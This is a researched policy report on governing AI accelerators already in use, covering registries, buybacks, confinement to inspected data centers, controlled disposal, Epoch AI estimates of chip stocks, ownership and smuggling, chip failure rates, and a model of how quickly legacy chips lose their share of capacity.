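# Registering, buying back and retiring AI accelerators already in use

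## What makes an AI chip ungoverned, and why do rules for new chips miss it?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run artificial intelligence models, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100, AMD's MI250 and Google's TPU. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, so legislators and researchers who want to oversee AI often start by asking where the chips are and what they are used for. Most of their proposals concern future chips, which might, for example, report their location or stop working when a license lapses. Companies, universities and governments already own millions of accelerators that do neither. Four policies could deal with these older chips: registering them, paying owners to give them up, allowing them only in inspected data centers, and controlling how owners dispose of them.

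### Chips, servers and clusters

Accelerators work in groups. A typical H100 server holds eight, and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 has 72 newer chips in one rack. Operators wire servers together into clusters, the largest of which contain more than 100,000 chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) distinguishes accelerators from gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 by how fast the chips can exchange data. A good gaming card calculates quickly, but training a large model requires hundreds or thousands of chips to exchange partial results for weeks, and slow links leave them idle until data arrives.

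Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is a poor measure of computing power, so counts are usually converted into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, which is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100e. The unit doesn't account for memory or the speed of the links between chips, so two clusters with the same H100e figure may not be equally good at training.

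That definition comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a draft treaty. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt on progress toward AI that outperforms people at every mental task. The draft covers existing chips in unusual detail, with a full article on gathering them into monitored facilities and an appendix on how to find them.

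According to the draft, sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed in a faster 8-bit format, they would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The larger figure is roughly a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would reach it in about three hours.

### What new chips could do, and old ones mostly cannot

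Proposals for new chips often include location verification, operating licenses and usage reports. Location verification usually relies on timing: a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. An operating license is a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator must renew periodically, and a security module blocks the chip when the key expires. Usage reports rely on a protected area of the chip that lets an owner prove a statement about a job, such as how much computation a training run took, without handing over the data. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes licenses and usage reports in detail.

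Some hardware mechanisms for governing AI chips are closer to use than others. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 of them by readiness and finds that counting operations on the chip itself still needs research and development. Ansari repeats CNAS's estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take four more years before enough chips carried them.

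Location checks are further along, at least politically. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way of tracking advanced chips, and in mid-November 2026 lawmakers were still considering it for the annual defense bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia staff had privately told him the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The draft bill lists timed signals, facility inspections and company attestations as possible methods. Only timed signals require the chip itself to do anything, so inspectors can count chips of any age.

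Missing hardware is one obstacle to adding the features to chips already sold. A chip's reply to a location check can be trusted only if the chip signs it with a secret key that the owner cannot extract. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies protecting that key as the main security problem. Recent accelerators contain some of the necessary parts, but CNAS warns that commercial versions seldom have defenses against a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

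Software can add some controls using existing hardware. The same CNAS report suggests that chips bound for risky destinations carry new firmware, the control software built into a chip, with an early form of operating license. But once a chip has been sold, as Scher and colleagues point out, an owner who wants to stay hidden can decline the update. They suggest bundling the tracking with essential security patches, which might bring in ordinary owners but would do little against a government running a secret project.

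The remaining option is to retrofit chips physically. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of a guard processor, a second chip that supervises the accelerator from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Such an add-on is easier to attack than a part designed into the chip from the start, according to the blog post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*. Scher and colleagues expect retrofitting to take one to two years, provided that authorities are already tracking the chips. Retrofitting old chips therefore depends on first having a record of them, because technicians need to be able to find them.

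### Stock and flow

Rules for new chips apply to the flow of accelerators that makers sell each year from some date onward. The stock of accelerators already in service shrinks only when chips wear out or owners retire them.

In an invented example, a country has 100 units of computing capacity when its rule takes effect, and makers then sell another 100 units a year, all with the new features. If none of the old chips fail, their share of the total falls to a quarter after three years, but there are still 100 units of them.

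Researchers disagree about which figure to watch. Scher and colleagues firmly argue that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Barnett (2026) takes the same view in *The Closing Window*, but this is not independent support because Barnett also co-wrote the MIRI draft. They reason that a hidden pool big enough for one large training run defeats a ban on such runs, whatever its share of the world total. Better algorithms also make the pool more useful over time. The MIRI draft adopts an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an unchanged cluster could, after three years, train what would originally have taken 27 times as many chips.

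Shavit, however, expected old chips to matter less as new ones got faster. Aarne and Petrie (2025) develop this idea in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, arguing that algorithmic gains help everybody, so whoever has the most computing power stays ahead and can use part of that lead for defenses. On this view, it is enough to govern the newest chips at any given time, and a leftover pool of old ones is tolerable.

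Whether a rule for new chips is enough depends on the threat. If the worry is a rival state pulling ahead, relative capacity is what to measure, and the rule will be mostly sufficient given time. If the worry is that someone trains a system able to help design a pathogen, the danger begins at some fixed level of ability, and old chips come closer to reaching it each year. Aarne and Petrie's answer to this second worry relies on defenders keeping pace, which nobody can promise. They still want a census of existing chips with a low threshold for registration, because they think the record would be cheap to keep and would make stricter oversight much easier later.

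### How a chip ends up ungoverned

An AI chip is ungoverned when no authority can check where it is and who owns it, either through the chip itself or through an inspection. An old chip can therefore still be governed. An H100 that a large cloud company bought in 2023 has no tamper-proof location feature, but it is a governed accelerator if inspectors can enter the building and match its serial number to a list.

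Most commonly, a chip is ungoverned because somebody bought it before any rule existed and no official recorded it. The owner may be willing to report it. Resale makes chips harder to trace. A manufacturer generally knows its first customer, but if that customer is a startup that fails and sells its servers to a broker, the ownership record can end with the broker. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) reported that even for exports, where controls already applied, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that enforces those controls, had no reliable way of knowing where chips were supposed to be.

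Smuggling is the hardest case because the people involved avoid leaving accurate records. Estimates of its scale are rough and have risen steeply. The CNAS paper estimated that hundreds of controlled chips, perhaps the low thousands, would reach China in 2023. Two years later, Scher and colleagues put the total at between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, a range so wide mainly because so little is known. Governments can also add to the problem. Barnett notes that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and that many may refuse to open military data centers to outsiders.

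### Four policies for the existing stock

A registry is an official record of which chips exist, who owns them and where they are. To cover chips already in use, it needs retroactive registration, which requires owners to report chips they bought before reporting was mandatory.

A buyback pays owners cash for surrendering a chip, while a trade-in gives them credit toward a governed replacement. Both require the owner's consent and a source of funding.

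Under confinement, which the technical literature calls consolidation, owners may keep their chips only in declared data centers open to inspectors. They can still use the chips over a network, as cloud customers already do.

Under controlled disposal, a broken or surplus chip stays registered until someone certifies that it has been destroyed. Otherwise, a repair shop could fix a chip that the record lists as permanently out of use.

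The early papers on these ideas were written when far fewer chips were in use. In March 2023 Shavit proposed tracking chips through the supply chain so that nobody could quietly amass a large number. Shavit described chips already in circulation as a limitation of the plan, because there were hundreds of thousands of them and governments might be unable to retrofit many of them or even locate them. In October 2023 Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, writing for CNAS, proposed a registry of exported chips, with random inspections and a requirement that owners report any chip they resold, destroyed or lost.

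Later work on verifying international agreements extended the focus from chip exports to all large chip holdings. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart described a two-step method in which inspectors first locate the chips and then use cameras or on-chip checks to make sure they stay there. In 2025 Aarne and Petrie dealt directly with chips already in use, suggesting a census based on chipmakers' records and then a recall of some chips for retrofitting. The MIRI draft combined registration, compensation, confinement and certified destruction in one scheme.

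### One set of tools, two purposes

Supporters of these policies have different goals. Advocates of export enforcement want to keep advanced chips out of China and other restricted destinations, and their policy can still work if a few chips go missing. CNAS designed its inspections to detect the smuggling of 10,000 chips or more, about enough for a large training cluster, and hoped that enforcement could limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year.

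Advocates of halting AI development need far broader controls. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of every cluster above 16 H100 equivalents, in the United States as well as China, and would require each country to prove to the other that it is hiding nothing. Barnett argues for building many of these tools before anyone decides to use them. He writes that governments that only want to slow or steer AI development would need largely the same tools, and that chips may be impossible to gather up again once they have spread widely.

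According to Barnett, most AI chips are in American data centers, so even an accurate register of exports would omit most of the chips that a halt would have to cover.

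## How many accelerators are already in use, and who has them?

Chipmakers seldom say how many accelerators they have sold, so outsiders have to estimate sales from company accounts. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its *Methodology* puts total sales at about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, including more than 10 million sold in 2025.

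A registry would have to list physical chips, and Epoch AI's figures for individual models add up to roughly 19 million of them, about half of them Nvidia's. This total is close to the one in H100 equivalents (H100e) only by chance, because chips differ widely in computing power. One of Google's most common TPU models counts as a fifth of an H100e, while Nvidia's newest chips count as about two and a half each.

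### From revenue to chips

Epoch estimates the number of Nvidia chips from the company's reported quarterly revenue from data center computing hardware. It splits that revenue among chip models, mostly using what executives say on earnings calls, and divides each model's share by an estimated average price. It then converts the chip counts to H100e using each model's top speed on 8-bit numbers. The MIRI draft treaty uses 16-bit numbers, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that the choice rarely changes the ratio between two chips' speeds.

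For July to September 2025, Epoch AI's central estimates for Nvidia work out like this:

| Chip | Sales | Average price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $23.3 billion | $43,000 | 541,000 | 1,367,000 |
| B200 | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 347,000 | 877,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $3.2 billion | $25,000 | 127,000 | 127,000 |
| H20 | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,000 | 2,600 |
| Total | $39.5 billion | | 1,032,000 | 2,373,000 |

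The B200 and B300 belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which replaced the Hopper generation of the H100 and H200. The H20 is a Hopper chip that Nvidia slowed down for China to comply with US export rules, so 17,000 of them add little computing power.

Prices are a large source of error. Epoch estimates that the average B300 cost between $38,000 and $49,000. At the low price, $23.3 billion would have bought about 612,000 chips, and at the high price about 475,000. The full model repeatedly draws each uncertain input at random, and 90% of the results for the B300 fall between 461,000 and 638,000 chips.

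Outsiders have had one good chance to check the method against Nvidia's own figures. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwells outside China. Huang was counting the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately, so the second figure means 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.5 million Blackwells for the same period. Its Blackwell estimate is about 15% below Nvidia's figure, and Epoch has not found out why.

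Less information is available about other makers' chips. Google designs its own TPUs and buys them through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch estimates how much of Broadcom's revenue comes from Google, then estimates the price of the chips from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's likely profit margin. For Huawei, Epoch relies on other analysts and estimates 800,000 chips in 2025, four times the US Commerce Department's figure. Epoch leaves out several smaller product lines, including Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, and believes all the omitted lines make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

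Epoch's estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was far too high. In January 2026 its data carried a note that it was "relatively confident" Amazon had shipped more than 2 million. Amazon then announced that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a cut from about 2.5 million to match. In a separate revision that January, Epoch raised its estimate of the capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%. The top of most of Epoch's 90% ranges is about twice the bottom, and the Amazon case suggests that even ranges this wide can be too narrow when a company has disclosed little.

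The total also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, using Nvidia accounts that ran only to October. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* found that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, most of the installed base is less than two years old, and each year's delay in passing a rule for new chips could at least double the pool of legacy accelerators.

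### A few companies own most of it

Epoch AI assigns Nvidia's chips to owners using Nvidia's statements about how much of its data center revenue comes from the biggest cloud companies, along with analysts' estimates for each company. Its *Methodology* for chip ownership puts Microsoft's share of that revenue at about 21% in 2025. Microsoft's share of the chips would be slightly higher because large buyers pay less per chip. If large buyers make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. If *h* is one half and *d* is between 5% and 10%, they get 1.03 to 1.06 times as many. Leaving out the H20s, Microsoft would have received about 220,000 of the chips in the table above, or roughly 520,000 H100e.

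Repeating this for every quarter and adding the companies' own chips shows that ownership is very concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, often called the hyperscalers, owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings alone at about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

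Concentrated ownership helps a registry, since five companies could report more than two-thirds of the world's capacity from their own asset records. Many of the chips have never changed hands. Google's TPUs and Amazon's chips make up well over a third of the 19 million chips, and until the end of 2025 Epoch assigned all of them to the companies that designed them. That is changing, because the AI developer Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs for itself.

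Owners and users are often different companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all of them rented. A duty on the owners of these chips would therefore fall mostly on the companies that rent them out, such as Microsoft and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave.

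An owner's nationality doesn't show where its chips are, because American companies also build data centers abroad. Epoch AI has used customs records to study location separately. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. China's share is higher by location than by ownership, and smuggled chips may explain part of the difference.

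### Sold, retired, located, unaccounted for

The number of accelerators unaccounted for worldwide is the number sold, minus those that owners have retired and those whose location somebody can confirm.

Epoch doesn't model retirement, but so far this makes little difference to a total measured in H100e. Its data for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100e, so even if owners had scrapped every accelerator from those two years, the total of 20 million would fall by only 8%. Most of those accelerators are probably still running, although how long they last is disputed. Retirement matters more in a count of individual chips. Nvidia sold nearly 900,000 A100s in those two years, equivalent to only about 280,000 H100e, and investigators could spend a lot of time looking for A100s that have already been scrapped.

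Public information shows the location of much less than half of the world's deployed AI computing power. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that Epoch's count for July 2026 included more than 60 very large sites, in operation or under construction, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100e. Epoch estimated that this was roughly 27% of deployed AI computing power, which implies a world total of about 44 million H100e.

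That total looks high compared with Epoch's other work. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the capacity sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would have become about 30 million by the middle of 2026. The known sites represent 27% to 40% of the world's capacity, depending on which total is right, which leaves 60% to 73% with no publicly known address. The untraced share could be higher, because some of the listed sites were unfinished. Tech Jack Solutions reported in June 2026 that Epoch's separate list of computing clusters covered an estimated 10% to 20% of world cluster performance.

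But most of these untraced chips presumably sit in ordinary data centers, whose owners know where they are and have never had to tell anyone. Subtracting chips owner by owner gives a better idea of how many a government would have to search for. The figures below use Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025 and don't account for retired chips.

| | H100e |
|---|---|
| All recorded sales | 20,000,000 |
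| Five hyperscalers | 14,200,000 |
| Chinese companies, through legal channels | 1,100,000 |
| CoreWeave | 850,000 |
| Smuggled to China | 660,000 |
| xAI | 550,000 |
| Tesla | 120,000 |
| No named owner | about 2,500,000 |

About an eighth of the world's capacity is left over, enough for 25 clusters of 100,000 H100e each. According to Epoch AI, many of these chips probably belong to dozens of small cloud companies. Others are in projects that governments outside the United States have promoted as "sovereign AI". This category brought in 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025 and overlaps heavily with the small cloud companies.

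The leftover figure is much less certain than the total, because any error in the other rows carries into it. In April 2026 Epoch found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips when calculating the holdings of "other" owners. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data says the mistake had added about 1 million H100e, or 5% of the world total. An error of that size would change the leftover figure by 40%. If total sales were 10% higher than Epoch thinks and the named owners held no more than estimated, the leftover figure would be 4.5 million H100e.

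Some chips are also in storage. Epoch estimates that CoreWeave ended 2025 with about 79,000 chips that it had bought but could not yet power. Inspectors who visited only working data centers would miss them.

### Smuggled chips

The row for smuggled chips comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e through the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

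Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch calls these steps diversion and resale, and made a separate estimate of the total number of smuggled chips from each.

Epoch listed court cases and press investigations into diversion involving about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for roughly nine-tenths of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had found about 86,000 at the company's sites, which leaves about 50,000 missing. Epoch treats both cases as allegations, and its model allows that none of the missing Megaspeed chips went to China.

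Epoch then lowers the total to account for exaggerated or false claims and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters most. Epoch guesses that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. There is no direct evidence for the rate, so Epoch drew on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the genuine cases on the list came to 200,000 H100e, the true total would be 250,000 at 80% detection and 2 million at 10%.

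For its resale estimate, Epoch multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, and Epoch assumes most sell between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. The median resale estimate is about 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 for the diversion estimate. Epoch averages the two, giving the diversion estimate more weight because court documents often state quantities.

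Averaging makes the combined range narrower than either original range (180,000 to 1.6 million for diversion and 230,000 to 2.3 million for resale). That would be reasonable if the two estimates were independent, but several of the same smugglers appear in both sets of evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than Epoch's headline range.

Grunewald and Fist's 2025 report for CNAS estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch's figure for the same year is 169,000. Epoch took much of its dealer model from CNAS, so the similarity of the two figures is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The gap is larger in H100 equivalents (H100e), with 103,000 for CNAS and 159,000 for Epoch, because Epoch thinks more of the chips were Hoppers and fewer were older A100s.

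Trade records provide a check that doesn't depend on reporters or prosecutors. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Malaysian and Chinese trade records for 2024 and 2025. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $25,000 per H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 130,000 H100e, which is a fifth of Epoch's median estimate from this route alone. Epoch says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling. The records can also differ for innocent reasons, for example when goods travel through a third country and each customs office lists a different trading partner.

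### Which private records could a government demand?

A government could remove most of the error in the sales total by legally requiring chipmakers to disclose their shipment records, at least for the makers it can compel. Chipmakers know exactly how many accelerators they have shipped, and a list of serial numbers would identify each one.

The makers know less about who has the chips now. Nvidia often sells to server manufacturers, which install the chips and sell the finished machines. In its annual report, Nvidia estimates its revenue from indirect customers using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. About a fifth of its revenue in its latest financial year came from customers headquartered in Taiwan, and it estimated that 76% of their data center purchases were for end customers in the United States and Europe.

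The server makers' invoices would fill that gap. They list the buyer of each machine, and a manufacturer that records components can say which chips are inside. But if the buyer is a front, the invoices don't show who actually has the machines. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the company named on the orders didn't have the capacity to store or use the servers, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The invoices would have looked normal, so an official would have had to compare the orders with the buyer's floor space and power supply to notice a problem.

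Distributors' sales records cover smaller buyers, but only those who buy from official distributors. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese public contracts for restricted chips. Its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a contract that a state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, awarded for a system with four A100s. The contract shows where the chips were going, but the supplier was not an authorized Nvidia distributor, so authorized distributors' records may show no sale to that supplier.

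Warranty and service records would be useful because they are more recent than sales records. When an owner returns a failed chip, the maker learns who had it months or years after the first sale. Large orders can also lead to site visits. One broker told reporters that a $120 million order had triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check the installation. But a visit only confirms where the servers are on that day. Chips that never fail leave no service record, and somebody with smuggled chips has good reason not to make a warranty claim.

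Import filings record goods crossing borders, usually by value and product category rather than by serial number. The trail can end after two or three crossings. Fortune (2025) reported that Singapore's government had established that servers from the United States, possibly containing Nvidia's AI chips, went on from Singapore to Malaysia, but it did not know their final destination. A sale within one country produces no import filing.

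## How long does an old accelerator stay useful?

Governments cannot rely on waiting for legacy accelerators to go out of use instead of searching for them, because few chips fail permanently. Owners also retire working chips when they have a better use for the power and space or when the maker stops supporting them, but others can still use those chips.

### Failures and replacements

The most quoted failure figure comes from Meta, which trained its Llama 3 language model on up to 16,384 H100s. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Faulty GPUs (graphics processing units, Nvidia's type of accelerator) caused 148 of the stoppages, and faults in their memory caused another 72. At that rate, these two kinds of fault would cause about nine stoppages a year per 100 chips, which people often repeat as a 9% failure rate. As Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Meta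 counted interruptions, not chips it had to replace. Thousands of chips work in step during training, so one memory error can halt them all, and the chip responsible often works again after a restart.

Many failures in large training jobs don't destroy a chip. Meta's later figures, in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), show a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, or about 29,000 a year. If each one destroyed a chip, Meta would lose nearly 30% of the cluster annually. But in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, GPU memory and faulty GPU computation together caused only 30% of interruptions. Other causes included software bugs, maintenance, storage drives and network cables. *Leto* (2026) cites two studies in which operators could resume on the same hardware without resetting it, one after 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance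 and the other after 73% of failures on 256 GPUs.

Replacement records are better evidence. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied system logs and job records from Delta, a university supercomputer in Illinois. Its operators replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days, or about 0.36% and 0.82% a year. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors in those 895 days, about 3,700 for each replacement.

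Six replacements are too few for a precise rate. If they occurred at random, the 95% range extends to about 0.9% a year for the A100s and 3% for the H100s. Delta's chips were also busy only about half the time, and the study ended before any of them had been in service there for three years.

*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the best recent test of older chips, a cluster built from 128 second-hand V100s, the model Nvidia sold before the A100. One GPU failed in a year of continuous use, again a rate of about 0.8%, although the researchers had stress-tested the chips beforehand and rejected the weak ones. Five ordinary processors and two network cards also failed.

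Some reported rates are much higher. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM. Without repairs, IBM would have lost between a fifth and nearly half of its hardware in a year, but many of those failures called for vendor repair. Design faults can also affect a whole batch. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* describes a machine with 18,688 GPUs that ran productively for six years, although its operators had to rework the GPU assemblies twice and the circuit boards once.

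At a failure rate of 1% a year, 97% of legacy chips would still work after three years and 90% after ten. The ten-year figure assumes that chips don't fail faster as they age, and nobody has yet been able to observe whether that is true of H100s.

### Why owners retire working chips

Cloud companies have kept GPUs for longer than many critics assume. According to Zeoli, Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 in September 2025, eight years after its launch, and Google Cloud shut down its last P100s, an older model, in September 2026, after nine years. Alphabet's infrastructure chief has said the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs run at full utilization. These are the longest service lives. Cao and colleagues put a typical first deployment at about three years, roughly the length of the warranty, and Epoch AI assumes a lifespan of three to six years.

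An owner has reason to keep running a chip as long as it earns more than it costs to run, whatever its original price. Zeoli puts the cost of running an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, nearly all of it for data center space, and the chip's rental price at $1.02 to $1.58 an hour. The rental price has fallen by about 18% a year since 2020. At that rate, it would reach the running cost between 2031 and 2033, when the A100 design will be 11 to 13 years old. In August 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029.

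A shortage of electricity can lead owners to retire accelerators sooner. In Cao and colleagues' tests with a model of 70 billion parameters, Nvidia's B200 produced about 2.4 times as much text as an A100 for the same spending on electricity, partly because the B200 ran newer software. An owner who cannot get more power can therefore more than double output by replacing A100s, even if they still make money.

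Replaced chips often go to new owners. The table compares prices for new chips (Epoch AI), second-hand chips (Cao and colleagues) and chip rental (Zeoli).

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| New | $10,000 to $15,000 (2022–2023) | $22,000 to $30,000 (2025) |
| Second-hand, March 2026 | $1,900 (40 GB) or $5,800 (80 GB) | $18,500 |
| Hourly rent, 2026 | $1.02 to $1.58 | $2.35 (one-year contract, March); $2.75 (spot, September) |

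H100 rents exceeded $8 an hour in 2023 and then fell. The price of a one-year contract reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose by nearly 40% in five months. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to demand for Anthropic's models and for open models, and to AI companies spending newly raised capital. The recovery has not reached the oldest chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows that the median advertised rent for a group of chips that includes the A100 and H100 rose from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, while the median for an older group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. These are rough trends because the mix of listings changes from month to month.

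In March 2026, V100s sold in bulk for about $60 each, down from a launch price of $10,000, and Cao and colleagues could have rebuilt their whole 128-chip cluster for $22,000. The cluster's nominal speed is just over 16 H100e, which exceeds the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. Sixteen H100s cost more than twenty times as much in 2025.

The nominal figure overstates what the V100 can do, because the chip has little memory and slow links. Running the 70-billion-parameter model, the cluster produced 1,512 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, compared with 19,885 for eight H100s, or less than 4% as much per H100e. In the United States, each token cost nearly three times as much as on second-hand H100s, counting purchase and electricity over three years. An 8-billion-parameter model, though, was cheaper to run on V100s than on any newer chip the researchers tested.

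The first owner records a sale like this as a retirement, but the chip is still in use and, like any resold chip, harder to trace.

Old chips still work after vendor support ends, but they become less convenient to use. In August 2025 Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from version 13.0 of CUDA, its programming software. Owners can keep using earlier versions, and Cao and colleagues wrote their own program for running models on V100s. Researchers do eventually switch to newer chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that mentions of the V100 in research papers will fall by 34% this year, while mentions of the six-year-old A100 will hold steady at about 15,000, still well ahead of the H100 and H200 combined. The end of support is also a drawback for regulators, because a maker that no longer updates a chip cannot add tracking through updates.

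### What depreciation periods measure

Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it, and investors often treat this depreciation period as an estimate of how long chips last. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft extended theirs from three or four years to six in the early 2020s, according to theCUBE Research.

In 2025 the companies diverged. Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers and retired others early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. In a filing quoted by Behind the Balance Sheet, it cited the faster pace of AI development. Meta lengthened its period to 5.5 years from January 2025, which cut that year's depreciation expense by $2.92 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. PYMNTS reported that Microsoft extended its data center lifespans in July 2026, though that term can cover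 buildings as well as chips.

The investor Michael Burry argues that a realistic depreciation period would be two to three years, and that the largest companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the current periods are unreasonable. Even if Burry is right, governments could not count on the chips going out of use after three years, because his claim is about how long a chip earns enough to justify its price. A chip can be economically obsolete and still running, as Rajgopal (2026) writes in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*

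### The case for waiting, in numbers

The stronger argument for waiting is that the world's stock of AI computing power is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and projects that it will grow two- to threefold in 2026.

Suppose a rule takes effect when the world has 100 units of capacity, and it covers every chip sold afterwards. Each year, total capacity grows by a factor *g* and owners retire a fraction *r* of the remaining legacy chips, which nobody then uses again. The legacy share of capacity after *t* years is ((1 − *r*)/*g*)^*t*. The table assumes that capacity triples each year (*g* = 3) and compares no retirement with an illustrative rate of 20% a year.

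| Years after the rule | Total capacity | Legacy, none retired | Share | Legacy, 20% retired a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 33% | 80 | 27% |
| 2 | 900 | 100 | 11% | 64 | 7% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 100 | 4% | 51 | 2% |

The old chips' share falls mainly because the total grows. Even if none are retired, it falls to 1/27 after three years, and retiring a fifth of them every year only halves that.

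A steady 20% is probably too optimistic for the first few years, because most of the stock is new. If sales had also been tripling before the rule, about two-thirds of the legacy capacity would be less than a year old when it took effect. With a service life of exactly six years, 96% of that capacity would still be running after three years and 67% after five, and the last of it would stop during the sixth year. With a three-year life, all of it would be gone by the end of the third year, so waiting would work quickly. But six-year-old A100s still rent for more than twice their running cost, which is strong evidence against so short a life.

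Slower growth weakens the argument. Assuming no chips are retired, the legacy share after three years is 12.5% if capacity doubles each year and 30% if it grows by half each year. Epoch AI thinks a slowdown is plausible because annual spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion and could not keep rising at recent rates without an extraordinary economic boom.

Faster growth in capacity also makes delay worse, because makers sell more ungoverned chips before the rule begins. If capacity triples each year, a one-year delay raises the legacy stock from 100 units to 300, and its share of total capacity three years from now from 4% to 11%. A two-year delay raises the stock to 900 units and the share to 33%. CNAS allowed 18 months to four years for developing on-chip mechanisms. If a rule had to wait that long, the legacy stock would grow to between 5 and 81 times its present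 size.

The example also assumes that every new chip is governed. If 5% of new capacity escapes the rule, through smuggling or makers outside its reach, the ungoverned stock grows from 100 units to 230 in three years. Its share of the total falls to 8.5% and can never drop below 5%.

### A smaller share of a more capable stock

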